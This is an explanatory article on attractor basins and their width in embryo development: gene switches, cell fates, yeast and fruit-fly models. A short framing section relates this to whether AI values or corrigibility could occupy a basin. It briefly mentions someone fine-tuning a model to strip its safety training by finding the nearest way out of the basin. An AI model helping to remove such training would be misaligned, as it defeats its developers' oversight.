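# Attractor Basins in Embryo Development and in the Values of AI Systems

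## Attractors, basins and what "width" means

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a changing system approaches from nearby and returns to after a small disturbance. Developmental biologists use the idea to explain why embryos of one species keep producing the same cell types and body plan even though their genes and growing conditions vary. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, hope that values could work in a similar way. Nobody knows how to write down exactly what an AI system should value, but an exact description might not be necessary if values that started out roughly right tended to become right and stay that way.

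### Waddington's landscape

The biological version goes back to the British embryologist Conrad Hal Waddington, who published a first picture of it in 1940 and the best-known one in his book *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957). A ball, representing a developing cell, rolls down a slope cut by valleys and enters one branch wherever a valley forks. The place where it comes to rest represents the kind of cell it has become. Waddington called this the epigenetic landscape. He thought of the genes as lying under it, as "the geological structure which moulds the form of the valley" (quoted in Casey, Stumpf and MacArthur, *Theory of cell fate*, 2019). The landscape is more a picture than a theory, and Vittadello, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics*, object that a fixed surface has trouble representing cycles, randomness and a cell's surroundings.

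Waddington wanted the picture to explain what he called canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance. The valley walls produce this effect in the landscape, because a ball pushed a little way up one side rolls back towards the valley floor.

An embryo knocked off course by a shock on its fifth day has to rejoin the path of a normal six-day embryo; going back to day five would be a failure. Waddington called this return to a path homeorhesis. *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model* contrasts it with the more familiar homeostasis, which keeps a system at a point, as with body temperature. For anything still growing or learning, the stability that matters is that of the path.

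### A gene that switches itself on

The smallest useful example has one gene. Kadiyala, Sprinzak and colleagues (2025), in *From genes to patterns*, consider a gene whose protein promotes its own production. Call the amount of protein $X$. That single number is the state, meaning the list of quantities that change over time (here a list of one). The rule of change, which moves the state from one moment to the next, is production minus loss:

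$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \beta + \sigma\,\frac{X^n}{K^n + X^n} - \gamma X$$

Here $\beta$ is the background rate of production, $\sigma$ is the most the feedback can add to that rate, $K$ is the level at which the feedback reaches half strength, $n$ is how sharply the feedback turns on, and $\gamma$ is the rate of loss.

For example, with no background production and $\sigma = 2.5$, $K = 1$, $n = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, production and loss balance at exactly three levels, 0, 0.5 and 2. A cell that starts at 0.4 loses protein faster than it makes it and falls to 0. A cell that starts at 0.6 climbs to 2, and one that starts at 3 falls to 2. So 0 and 2 are attractors, the "off" and "on" states. The level 0.5 is the basin boundary, which separates starting states that lead to different attractors. The levels above it form the basin of attraction of the on state.

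Feedback brings any starting level above 0.5 to 2. Alignment researchers would like the values of AI systems to have a similar property. But the off state is also an attractor, and the same feedback loop holds a cell there just as reliably, so a state can be an attractor without being desirable.

A cell can also lose the on state without any disturbance to $X$. With these numbers, the two upper balance points lie at $(\sigma \pm \sqrt{\sigma^2 - 4})/2$. As $\sigma$ falls from 2.5 to 2, the on attractor moves down and the boundary moves up until they meet at $X = 1$. When $\sigma$ is below 2, the on state no longer exists and every cell ends up off. This is a bifurcation, a change in conditions at which an attractor appears, disappears or splits. Restoring $\sigma$ afterwards does not turn the cells back on, because they are by then at 0, which is still an attractor.

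### Cell types as attractors

A human cell has about 20,000 genes. Even if each could only be on or off, Casey and colleagues point out, that would allow some $2^{20,000}$ states, while traditional counts of human cell types come to two or three hundred. In 1969 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that this gap exists because cell types are the attractors of the gene regulatory network, the set of genes whose products switch one another on and off. *Cell Lineage Determination in State Space* (Huang, 2010) credits Kauffman with the first such proposal, though Casey and colleagues trace an early form of the idea to Waddington and to Max Delbrück in the 1940s.

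In Kauffman's model, every gene is either on or off, each has a fixed table that gives its next value for every combination of its inputs, and all of them update at once. Because there are finitely many states and the rule is deterministic, the network must eventually revisit a state, and from then on it repeats the same sequence. Every starting state therefore leads to an attractor. A three-gene example in *Current approaches to gene regulatory network modelling* has two attractors. One is a single state with only the third gene on, and the other is a cycle that alternates between a state with the first and third genes on and a state with only the second on.

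Kauffman drew the wiring and the tables at random because hardly anyone knew the real ones. He conjectured that with two inputs per gene, the number of attractors would be roughly the square root of the number of genes. *Robustness in Regulatory Interaction Networks* cites an apparent match in humans, who have about 200 tissues and 22,000 genes, the square root of which is about 150. The match has not held up. Fretter, Szejka and Drossel (2009), in *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks*, cite later work showing that such networks have unrealistically many attractors, and unrealistically long ones.

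The proposal that cell types are attractors does not depend on that count, because real networks are not random. Fretter and colleagues also simulated how selection changes random networks. They took a random network, let it settle, flipped each gene in turn, and scored how often the network returned to where it had settled. Then they altered the wiring or the tables and kept every alteration that did not lower the score. The networks reached a perfect score after only a few steps, and they typically ended with one attractor whose basin held more than 90% of all states. These are toy models of at most 90 genes, but in them selection for returning after disturbances easily produced a wide basin.

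### Three measures of width

The speed at which a system recovers from a small nudge depends on the basin's shape near the attractor, and may be no guide to the basin's width. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a simplified model of the Amazon rainforest. Above a critical share of tree cover the forest regrows, and below it the trees die off and savanna takes over. As the climate dries, the critical share rises towards the forest's normal cover, so a smaller loss is enough to turn the forest into savanna. Yet the forest recovers from small losses at exactly the same rate until the forest state vanishes.

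Width itself has at least three meanings.

*Distance to the boundary* is a worst-case measure, the distance from the attractor to the nearest state that does not lead back to it. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) calls this the minimal critical shock. For the one-gene switch, it is 1.5 from the on state and 0.5 from the off state. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) compares it to the rating of a bulletproof vest, because any smaller disturbance is harmless whatever its direction. The distance is hard to find. Klinshov and colleagues' method moves outwards until it leaves the basin, then follows the boundary towards the attractor until it can get no closer, but another part of the boundary may be closer. Finding an exit therefore only sets an upper limit on the distance, and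 failing to find one proves little.

Menck and colleagues introduced *basin stability*, the share of disturbances from which a system returns to its attractor. It is easy to estimate by drawing random states, letting each one run, and counting how many arrive at the attractor. Five hundred draws give a standard error below 2.3 percentage points, however many quantities the state contains. But the estimate depends on which disturbances one chooses to draw. If a shock resets the one-gene switch to a random level between 0 and 3, the on state has a basin stability of 83%. If the shock resets it to a random level between 0 and 1, the figure falls to 50%, even though the gene and the basin are the same.

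These two measures can disagree about which pushes are safer. Klinshov and colleagues computed both for a pendulum under a constant force, a standard model of a generator in a power grid. By basin stability, pushes against the force were always safer than pushes with it. By distance to the boundary, they became more dangerous once the force passed a certain strength.

The gap widens with the number of quantities in the state. Suppose the nearest exit lies at distance $d$ and random shocks have a size $q$ just above $d$. The share of shocks that get out then shrinks roughly as $(q-d)^{(N-1)/2}$, where $N$ is the number of quantities. With $N = 101$ and $q-d = 0.1$, this is around $10^{-50}$, ignoring constants. Random testing would almost certainly never find such an exit, but a shock of the same size aimed in the right direction would get out.

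*Escape time* is how long it takes ordinary noise to push the system out. Nicol-Benoit, le Goff and Michel (2013), in *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics*, build an actual landscape for a self-activating gene, taking the height at each level to be minus the integral of the rate of change. By analogy with statistical physics, exits then occur at a rate

$$k = A\,e^{-E/k_BT}$$

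where $E$ is the height of the barrier, $k_BT$ stands for the strength of the noise, and $A$ sets the time scale. The same construction for the switch above gives a barrier of 0.034 around the off state and 0.27 around the on state. The on state is three times as far from the boundary, its barrier is nearly eight times as high, and because the height sits in an exponent, noise that makes the off state leaky can leave exits from the on state some 900 times rarer (again ignoring $A$). Rare is not never, though. An adult human has 30 to 40 trillion cells, so an event with odds of one in a trillion per cell would still happen in dozens of them.

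When disturbances come as separate shocks, basin stability and escape time are linked. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) shows that if the system has time to recover between shocks, its chances of surviving each one multiply. With a basin stability of 99%, the chance of surviving a hundred such shocks is about 37%.

### The yeast cell cycle

A network small enough to check exhaustively shows how much depends on the choice of measure. *The Yeast Cell-Cycle Network Is Robustly Designed* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2004) models eleven proteins that control how budding yeast grows and divides. Each protein is either on or off. At each step, a protein switches on if the activation it receives outweighs the inhibition, switches off if the inhibition is stronger, and otherwise stays as it was, except that some proteins decay when nothing activates them. Li and colleagues ran the model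 from each of its 2,048 possible states.

Every starting state ended in one of seven resting states. One of the seven drew in 1,764 starting states, or 86%. It matches G1, the phase in which a real yeast cell grows and waits for the signal to divide. The next largest basins held 151 and 109 states.

The basin is large, but G1 is only one flip from its boundary, the smallest possible distance. Fretter and Drossel (2008) observed in *Response of Boolean networks to perturbations* that three of the other resting states differ from G1 by a single protein. Switching off the protein Sic1, for instance, leaves the model stuck in a state that no other state leads to. The model therefore returns to G1 after at most eight of the eleven possible single flips, or 73%, compared with 86% of states picked at random, so a small disturbance is more likely than a large one to prevent its return.

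Li and colleagues built random networks with the same numbers of proteins and links as the yeast model, and about one in ten had a basin at least as large as the yeast model's 86%. In the yeast model, trajectories from all over the state space also merge into the normal sequence of cell division before they reach G1, and only 0.25% of the random networks showed as much overlap. By this comparison, yeast is unusual more for its homeorhesis than for the size of its basin.

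### Four questions for every case

We can use evidence to test the claim that something "sits in a basin" if we specify its state, the rule by which that state changes, what disturbs it, and how far it can be disturbed and still return.

Comparisons between cells and AI systems most easily go wrong in identifying the state. In a cell, the state is the levels of gene products, and the network's wiring is fixed. In a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, the wiring is the weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, the weights are the state, so they don't correspond to the cell's fixed wiring. The training algorithm changes them, while the data and the objective, the score that the algorithm improves, stay fixed. The closest parallel to changing the weights in the yeast work is a separate experiment in which Li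 and colleagues deleted, added and reversed links in the network. Most of these changes altered the size of the main basin only a little. This is a different kind of robustness from returning to G1, because nothing in the model puts a deleted link back.

Training usually comes in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Most of the model's knowledge and abilities come from this stage. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, such as examples of helpful answers. Developers use it to move the weights to where they want them. If someone later fine-tunes the same model for another purpose, that is a disturbance from the developers' point of view.

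A disturbance can change a system's behaviour without changing its weights. One example is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested in and those it later encounters.

The rule of change does not have to be a training algorithm either. An AI system is corrigible if it helps its overseer, the person or group whose corrections it should accept, find and correct its mistakes, including mistakes in its goals. Such a system takes part in its own correction, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from this point when he argues that corrigibility has a basin of attraction.

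The right measure of how far a system can be pushed and still return depends on what is pushing it. Someone trying to remove a model's safety training will look for the shortest way out of the basin, so the relevant measure is the distance to the nearest boundary. When a customer fine-tunes the model on harmless data, a better measure is the share of such datasets that leave it safe. If a system keeps changing for years, even a low rate of escape from the basin matters.

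## Blood cells: two opposed genes, and the evidence that a cell type is an attractor

Bone marrow makes blood throughout life from precursor cells that can still become several types. At one early branch point, a precursor commits to either the erythroid lineage, which leads to red blood cells, or the myeloid lineage, which leads to white blood cells such as neutrophils and macrophages. Models of this branch point have become the standard picture of how a cell commits to one of two fates. Much of the experimental evidence that cell types are attractors also comes from blood cells, as does the most serious objection to the standard picture.

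### Two genes that repress each other

GATA1 pushes the precursor towards the erythroid lineage, and PU.1 pushes it towards the myeloid lineage. Both are transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. *Transcriptional network control of normal and leukaemic haematopoiesis* describes how each promotes its own production, and how GATA1 inhibits PU.1 both by binding to the DNA that controls the PU.1 gene and by blocking the PU.1 protein directly. PU.1 also inhibits GATA1. Similar pairs seem to be common. Pal, Ghosh and Bose (2014), in *Non-genetic heterogeneity, criticality and cell differentiation*, cite an analysis of 166 human cell types that found evidence of them at many other branch points in development.

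The simplest model leaves out the self-activation. The state is a pair of numbers, the amount $x$ of GATA1 and the amount $y$ of PU.1, and the rule of change is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+y^2} - x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+x^2} - y$$

Here $a$ is the fastest rate at which the cell can make either protein. The more PU.1 there is, the less GATA1 the cell makes, and vice versa. Each protein disappears at a rate equal to its amount, so one unit of time is the average lifetime of a protein molecule.

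At a steady state, production equals loss, so $x(1+y^2) = a$ and $y(1+x^2) = a$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $(x-y)(1-xy) = 0$, so either the two levels are equal or their product is 1. If their product is 1, the first equation reduces to $x + y = a$. Two different positive numbers whose product is 1 add up to more than 2, so unequal steady states exist only when $a$ is above 2.

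At $a = 2.5$ they are $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$. The one-gene switch gave the same two numbers because both models lead to the same quadratic equation. Both states are attractors, one with plenty of GATA1 and little PU.1, and the other with the reverse. There is also a steady state with about 1.11 of each protein, but a cell can't stay there for long. If GATA1 gets slightly ahead, it represses PU.1 a little more, so PU.1 represses GATA1 less and the lead grows.

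A cell with exactly equal amounts keeps them equal, since the two equations then say the same thing. Any inequality sends it to the attractor on that side. So the basin boundary is the line $x = y$, and the distance to it from either attractor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2-4}{2}}$$

which is about 1.06 at $a = 2.5$. That is the shortest way out, and it takes a coordinated push that lowers one protein by 0.75 and raises the other by the same amount. A disturbance that touches only one protein has to be larger. PU.1 in a GATA1-rich cell would have to jump from 0.5 to above 2.

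The model becomes much more fragile as $a$ approaches 2. At $a = 2.1$ the attractors are at about $(1.37, 0.73)$ and $(0.73, 1.37)$, and the distance to the boundary is only 0.45. Recovery also slows, because the slowest part of a small disturbance fades at a rate of $1 - 2/a$. That part takes about 3.5 units of time to halve at $a = 2.5$ and almost 15 at $a = 2.1$. Slow recovery is therefore a warning that the basin is shrinking, which it was not in the rainforest model.

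When $a$ drops below 2, the unequal states disappear and the equal state is the only attractor. As production rises through 2, one valley splits into two, which is Waddington's fork.

Real genes are unlikely to be so evenly matched. Suppose the cell's maximum rate of making PU.1 is slightly lower than its maximum rate of making GATA1. A PU.1-rich cell then has less PU.1 to suppress GATA1, so GATA1 rises slightly and PU.1 falls further. The PU.1-rich attractor and the boundary move towards each other. If the rates are unequal enough, the two meet and disappear, and every cell ends up rich in GATA1. The table shows how unequal the rates must be for this to happen, along with the other measures, for three strengths of production.

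| Fastest production rate, $a$ | Levels at an attractor | Distance to boundary | Slowest rate of return | Fall in one gene's production that abolishes its attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.37 and 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 2.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.20 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 3.73 and 0.27 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 19% |

In this model, the strength of the feedback sets both the width of the basins and how far the two genes can drift out of balance before one basin vanishes. At $a = 2.5$, the margin for imbalance is small. A cell could keep its identity after a doubling of the wrong protein, but would lose it if its own gene produced protein 5% too slowly for long enough.

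### What self-activation adds

Blood precursors can stay undecided through many divisions, which is awkward for a model whose undecided state sits on a boundary. Huang argues that self-activation solves this. If each protein also promotes its own production, the balanced state can become an attractor too, though a weaker one. Huang and three co-workers had published a model of this kind in 2007. In a version that Pal and colleagues use for comparison, GATA1 follows

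$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma\,\frac{x^n}{K^n + x^n} + b\,\frac{K^n}{K^n + y^n} - x$$

and PU.1 follows the mirror image. The first term is the self-activation from the one-gene switch, with strength $\sigma$. The second is the production that the other protein represses.

With $n = 4$, $K = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 1.05$, the model has three attractors. Two are committed states with about 2.05 of one protein and almost none of the other. The third is an undecided state with about 1.05 of each. A precursor can now return to the undecided state after a small disturbance. But if $\sigma$ falls below roughly 0.77, the undecided attractor disappears. A signal that weakened self-activation enough would therefore make the cell commit, without determining which of the two committed states it enters.

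It is unclear whether blood cells work like this. The third attractor depends on $n$ being well above 1, which would mean that the proteins act on DNA in groups, and Pal and colleagues see no substantial evidence that GATA1 and PU.1 do. They built a model with $n = 1$ in which the two proteins can also inactivate each other by binding together. This model has either one undecided state or two committed ones, but never three attractors. Commitment is a bifurcation in both models, but it happens when self-activation gets stronger in this model and when it gets weaker in the three-attractor model.

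### Two routes to a neutrophil

A pair of equations can show that two genes could produce attractors, but not that a whole cell, with thousands of active genes, has any. Huang, Eichler and colleagues (2005), in *Cell fates as high-dimensional attractor states of a complex gene regulatory network*, looked for an attractor in HL-60 cells, a human leukaemia cell line that can be made to mature into neutrophils. They triggered this change with two different chemicals and tracked the activity of 2,773 genes as the cells matured.

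The state here is a list of 2,773 numbers, so a cell can change in a huge number of ways. The two treatments initially changed the cells in different directions, but the two paths then converged on a common neutrophil state. We would expect this if the chemicals only pushed the cells over a boundary and the gene network took them the rest of the way. If each chemical had dictated the activity of every gene, there would be little reason for the paths to converge.

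Huang and colleagues followed only two paths. These could also have converged because the two chemicals trigger the same chain of events early on and differ only in side effects that later wear off. Even then, something has to bring the expression of the side-effect genes back to matching levels, so the experiment does support an attractor. It doesn't show how wide the basin is, because both paths led into it.

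### Extreme cells that drift back

A more direct test is to take cells away from the centre of their supposed attractor and see whether they return. Chang, Hemberg and colleagues did this in *Transcriptome-wide noise controls lineage choice in mammalian progenitor cells* (2008), using EML cells, a line of mouse blood precursors that can become either erythroid or myeloid. They grew a population from a single cell, so every cell had the same genes. Even so, the amount of Sca-1, a surface protein that marks stem cells, varied about a thousandfold between cells. This spread stayed the same for three weeks, and measurement error was far too small to explain it.

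Chang and colleagues isolated the roughly 15% of cells with the least Sca-1, the 15% in the middle and the 15% with the most, and grew each group separately. Sca-1 levels in each group began to spread out within hours, but it took more than nine days, and over twelve rounds of cell division, for all three groups to recover the original range.

The same happened across the genome. Just after sorting, more than 3,900 genes differed in activity between the low and high groups. Chang and colleagues measured the overall difference between two groups as one minus the correlation between their gene activity. Within six days, this difference fell from 0.061 to 0.012 between the middle and high groups, and from 0.027 to 0.009 between the low and middle groups. The low and high groups both moved back toward the middle, in thousands of genes at once, which is hard to explain if only Sca-1 was fluctuating.

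Random events in a cell keep disturbing its gene activity, and the network keeps pulling it back, so cells of one type occupy a cloud of states around the attractor rather than a single state. Huang likens the cloud to flies circling a light. When sorting isolates the cells at one edge of the cloud, those cells re-form the whole of it.

Chang and colleagues first tried a model with one resting point, a steady pull towards it and random noise. It fitted badly, partly because it could not produce the long tail of low-Sca-1 cells that eventually reappeared in the high group. A model with two overlapping subpopulations, and cells that occasionally switch between them, fitted better. In the middle and high groups, hardly any cells switched for the first four days, and then many did. So what looks like one cell type may be a broad basin with at least two shallower dips in it, which would help explain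 why the groups take more than a week to return.

A cell's temporary position in the cloud also affects how readily it becomes a red or white cell. When Chang and colleagues added erythropoietin, the hormone that promotes red-cell production, the low-Sca-1 group turned erythroid about seven times as fast as the high group. When they added the growth factors that promote white cells, the high group differentiated fastest. The low group had 260 times as much GATA1 messenger RNA (the working copy of the gene from which a cell makes the protein) as the high group, while the high group had 17 times as much PU.1 messenger RNA.

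The low-Sca-1 cells had not already committed to a fate, though. They still carried another stem-cell marker, divided normally, and, if left alone, regrew the full range of Sca-1 levels. Their bias faded as they drifted back, but Chang and colleagues could still detect it two weeks after sorting, long after the Sca-1 levels had evened out. Sca-1 is only one of thousands of variables in a cell's state, so it can return to normal before the others do.

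The experiment sets a lower limit on the basin's width. Cells at the extremes of a thousandfold range were still inside the basin, but noise had put them there, so the experiment tested only disturbances that the population produces and survives every day. Finding the basin's boundary requires a larger disturbance.

### Pushing cells into another basin

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka published the most famous push of this kind. They turned fibroblasts, ordinary cells of connective tissue, into cells that behave like embryonic stem cells and can develop into almost any cell type. They only had to make the fibroblasts produce extra OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and c-MYC, which are all transcription factors. Very few of the treated cells changed.

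*Reprogramming cell fates* (Huang, 2009) describes an apparent paradox in this. Few cells convert, which suggests that conversion is difficult, yet those that do convert reliably reach the whole pattern of a stem cell, which is far too complicated for four proteins to specify. The attractor account explains both facts. Few cells convert because the boundary is hard to cross. Those that cross it need no further instructions, because the network already has an attractor on the other side and settles into it.

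PU.1 and GATA1 can do something similar on a smaller scale. Forcing a line of erythroid (red blood cell) precursors to make PU.1 turns them into monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and shuts down their GATA1. Adding GATA1 to myeloid precursors fresh from the marrow turns some of them toward the erythroid lineage.

These pushes differ from the sudden shocks used to measure basin width. *Decoding cell fate* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between moving a cell from one attractor to another and reshaping the landscape under it. Forced production of a protein reshapes the landscape for as long as it lasts, so a small, steady push can eliminate a basin wide enough to absorb large shocks. In the two-gene model at $a = 2.5$, a single dose of PU.1 has to exceed 1.5 to flip a GATA1-rich cell. But a steady extra supply of only 0.05 per unit of time, a fiftieth of the gene's fastest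 rate, eliminates the GATA1-rich attractor. The cell slowly drifts to the PU.1 side and stays there when the supply stops.

Reprogrammed cells remain stem cells even when the added genes are no longer active. The extra factors therefore can't be what keeps them in that state, so the cells must have reached another attractor.

It also matters which genes one pushes. Lee, Kim and Cho (2024) observe in *Decoding the principle of cell-fate determination for its reverse control* that a cell's fate resists most molecular disturbances, but a few "master regulators" can change it. Among their other examples, researchers made liver cells resemble bile-duct cells by activating one protein, and made colon cancer cells work normally again by restoring one missing gene, even though the cells still had other powerful cancer mutations. In the terms of the previous section, cell types seem to have high basin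 stability but a short distance to the boundary in a few directions.

### The objection from live imaging

The two-gene model suggests one way the choice could begin. An undecided precursor has balanced amounts of GATA1 and PU.1 until one gets ahead by chance. Mutual repression then amplifies the lead, and the cell falls into one basin or the other. Chang and colleagues' results seem to fit this account, since the cells with more GATA1 were the most likely to become erythroid. But the results come from a snapshot, so they can't show whether GATA1 tipped those cells towards that lineage or rose because something else had already done so.

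Philipp Hoppe, Timm Schroeder and colleagues took stem and early precursor cells from the marrow of mice whose PU.1 glows yellow and whose GATA1 glows red, and filmed the cells as they divided and matured. In 2016 they reported that random shifts in the ratio of the two proteins do not start a cell's choice of type. The proteins appear to carry out and reinforce a choice the cell has already made.

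A film shows when a cell first displays a marker of its new type, but the cell may have chosen that type days earlier. Strasser, Hoppe and colleagues (2018), in *Lineage marker synchrony in hematopoietic genealogies refutes the PU.1/GATA1 toggle switch paradigm*, used family trees to infer when the choice was made. If two sisters and their two cousins all switch on the marker at about the same time, they more likely inherited the choice from their common grandmother than switched together by chance. Strasser and colleagues applied this reasoning to 54 family trees that ended in myeloid cells and 20 that ended in the lineage of red cells and platelets, drawn from a dataset of more than 10,000 tracked cells.

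They found that about 74% of the decisions fell in the first or second generation on film. The marker appeared an average of 78 hours later in the myeloid trees and 54 hours later in the others. Cells divided roughly every 12 hours, so several generations usually passed before a cell's choice became visible.

PU.1 production did not detectably change in the generation before the inferred decision, at the decision, or in the generation after. In the myeloid trees it rose only later, in the cells that were starting to show the marker.

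Failing to find a difference in a few dozen trees would be weak evidence by itself, so Strasser and colleagues also ran the test on a case where they knew the answer. They simulated family trees in which a PU.1/GATA1 switch started the choice, hid the protein levels, and estimated the decision times from the markers alone. PU.1 production shifted clearly at the estimated time in the simulated trees, so the method should have detected the same shift in the real cells if they worked that way.

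The estimated decision times also agreed with separate data. The earlier cells decide, the fewer colonies should contain both lineages, because most descendants of an early-deciding cell are of one kind. From their estimates, Strasser and colleagues predicted that 50–55% of colonies grown from single cells would be mixed, and the observed figure was 60% (±7 points). The decision times are still inferred from a model in which the chance of deciding depends only on time, and a cell's neighbours probably matter too. Even so, the timing is good evidence against the idea that a chance imbalance between PU.1 and GATA1 starts the choice.

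### What survives

The objection concerns how cells *enter* a basin. The three experiments above test what happens to cells that are already in a basin or have been pushed out of one, and none of them depends on PU.1 or GATA1 starting the cell's move into a basin. Strasser and colleagues themselves conclude that PU.1 "locks down the chosen lineage", which is what mutual repression does in the equations. *PU.1 as a Master Regulator of Immune Cell Development and Function* (2026) likewise reports that cells must keep PU.1 repressed to become red cells or platelet-producing cells. It also describes PU.1 as a "rheostat" whose graded levels bias precursors towards different fates, so a model with only a high and a low state is too coarse.

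If chance fluctuations in these two proteins don't start the choice, something else must move the cell out of its undecided state. Mojtahedi, Skupin and colleagues (2016), in *Cell Fate Decision as High-Dimensional Critical State Transition*, propose that outside signals flatten the undecided basin until it no longer holds the cell. They treated EML cells with erythropoietin, the white-cell growth factors, or both, and measured the activity of 17 relevant genes in individual cells over six days. The untreated cells formed a compact cloud. The treated cells spread out, were most scattered on day three, and had gathered into two tight clusters by day six, one erythroid and one myeloid.

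Mojtahedi and colleagues looked for two signs that a basin was flattening. First, cells should become less alike, because a flatter basin holds them less tightly to the same state. Second, gene expression levels should become more strongly correlated across cells, because a basin usually flattens in one direction first. Cells then spread out mostly along that direction, so the same genes vary together from cell to cell.

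In the two-gene model, the balanced state is the only attractor below $a = 2$. As $a$ rises toward 2, its basin flattens along the direction in which one protein increases and the other decreases. If small, independent noise of equal strength acts on both genes, the correlation between them goes from about −0.64 at $a = 1$ to −0.97 at $a = 1.9$, and the variance of each protein grows about twelvefold. Mojtahedi and colleagues found both signs in the real cells before the cells committed.

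They also found what they call "rebellious cells", which received the signal for one lineage but began developing towards the other. If the signal flattens the undecided basin and tilts it to one side, a few such cells should appear, because noise will sometimes carry a cell out against the tilt. There should be none if the signal simply steers cells to their destination.

Cells that received both signals were still between the two lineages on day three. They all then became myeloid, although they remained distinguishable from cells that had received the myeloid signal alone. The conflicting signals delayed commitment but did not produce a stable intermediate state, as one would expect if no attractor remains between the two lineages once the undecided state's attractor has disappeared.

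*A logic-incorporated gene regulatory network deciphers principles in cell fate decisions* (2024) later reanalyzed gene activity in EML cells given these signals, and also found a pattern that resembles a decision driven by signals more than one driven by noise. GATA1 rose gradually under erythropoietin, and PU.1 rose gradually under the white-cell factors.

The least certain part of this account is that the undecided state is an attractor. The best evidence comes from EML cells, in which Chang and colleagues saw cells at the extremes drift back and Mojtahedi and colleagues saw the basin flatten. But EML is a laboratory line that can keep dividing without maturing, and Mojtahedi and colleagues acknowledge that such cells may be stuck in an attractor that doesn't exist in the body. In Hoppe and colleagues' films of cells fresh from the marrow, most decisions came within a generation or two.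 Those cells may have been leaving a shallow basin, or crossing a part of the landscape with no basin.

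## The fruit fly's segments: a body plan as a stable pattern

A body needs the right types of cells in the right places, so the pattern across many cells has to be stable. Raju and Siggia (2023), in *A geometrical perspective on development*, point out that people use Waddington's landscape both for a single cell and, as Waddington did, for a whole organism. The state of a pattern is the list of gene-product levels in all the cells. Cells also signal to one another, so how a cell changes can depend on its neighbours.

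The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is a good animal for studying this because biologists know most of the genes that divide its embryo into 14 segments, and most of the ways those genes interact.

### How the embryo divides itself

The mother fly leaves messenger RNA for a protein called Bicoid at the head end of the egg. The protein spreads towards the tail and breaks down on the way, so its concentration falls exponentially along the egg. Hunchback, a second protein that the mother supplies, also becomes scarcer towards the tail.

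These maternal gradients control the gap genes, each of which switches on in one or more broad bands. The four relevant here are Krüppel, knirps, giant and the embryo's own copy of hunchback. At this stage the embryo is still one large cell with thousands of nuclei, so gap proteins can drift from one nucleus to the next. They regulate one another and the pair-rule genes, which switch on in narrower stripes. Membranes have separated the cells by the time the pair-rule genes switch on the segment polarity genes, in a pattern that repeats every four cells.

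The gap and pair-rule genes act only briefly, but the segment polarity genes stay active throughout the fly's life and maintain the boundaries that the earlier genes set.

Each step could pass on the errors of the previous step or reduce them. Researchers have detailed enough models of the gap genes and the segment polarity genes to determine which happens.

### Borders steadier than the gradient

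Manu, Surkova and colleagues (2009), in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, found that the border of the front band of hunchback, a gap gene, varies much less between embryos than the Bicoid gradient does. They measured Bicoid in 88 embryos and located the point in each where it fell to the level at which the band normally ends. The position of that point had a standard deviation of 4.6% of the egg's length, compared with 1.0%, roughly the width of one nucleus, for the actual border. The border would vary as much as the gradient if Bicoid positioned it in the simplest way, with hunchback switching off wherever Bicoid fell below a fixed level.

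To find out why, they modelled a row of 58 nuclei, which covers the egg from 35% of the way along to 92%. The state is the level of four gap proteins in each nucleus, 232 numbers in all. If $v_i^a$ is the level of protein $a$ in nucleus $i$, the rule of change is

$$\frac{dv_i^a}{dt} = R_a\,g(u_i^a) + D_a\,(v_{i-1}^a - 2v_i^a + v_{i+1}^a) - \lambda_a v_i^a$$

The three terms are production, exchange with the two neighbouring nuclei, and decay. Production rises along an S-shaped curve $g$ to a maximum of $R_a$ as the total input $u_i^a$ increases. That input adds up the effects of Bicoid, two other outside regulators and the gap proteins themselves, with positive weights for activation and negative weights for repression.

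Manu and colleagues fitted the model to the average levels of the gap proteins at nine points in time, not to the differences between embryos. Then they ran it 88 times, each time with the Bicoid gradient of a different embryo, and the hunchback border barely moved. When they switched off the effect of the gap genes on hunchback, the border varied almost as much as Bicoid.

| | Standard deviation (% of egg length) | Range (% of egg length) |
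|---|---|---|
| Bicoid threshold, preserved embryos | 4.6 | 20.6 |
| Bicoid threshold, live embryos | about 2 | about 10 |
| Hunchback border, just before gastrulation | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Hunchback border, model | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Hunchback border, model without gap-gene effects on hunchback | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| Hunchback border, embryos without Krüppel and knirps | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Hunchback border, normal embryos of the same age | 1.1 | 5.6 |

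In the model, repression keeps the hunchback border steady. Krüppel and Knirps proteins repress hunchback, and they are more plentiful behind the border. Extra Bicoid pushes hunchback expression further back, but repression is stronger there, so the border shifts only a little.

This explanation predicts a more variable border in embryos that lack both repressors, and the standard deviation did double in them. Removing only one repressor made no difference, which had earlier looked like evidence against the explanation.

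The reduction is probably smaller than the first figures suggest. Comparing preserved embryos under a microscope adds measurement error, and when Thomas Gregor and colleagues filmed Bicoid in live embryos, they found a standard deviation of about 2%. Based on that figure, the gap genes halve the variation. This fits the mutant results well, because without the two repressors the border varies about as much as Bicoid does in live embryos. But the live embryos were genetically similar and developed at one temperature, so Bicoid may vary more in the wild.

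The arrangement of activation and repression also does not guarantee a steady pattern. Manu and colleagues obtained 23 fitted versions of the model with almost identical arrangements, but only 15 of them kept all six studied borders steady.

### Changed conditions and changed states

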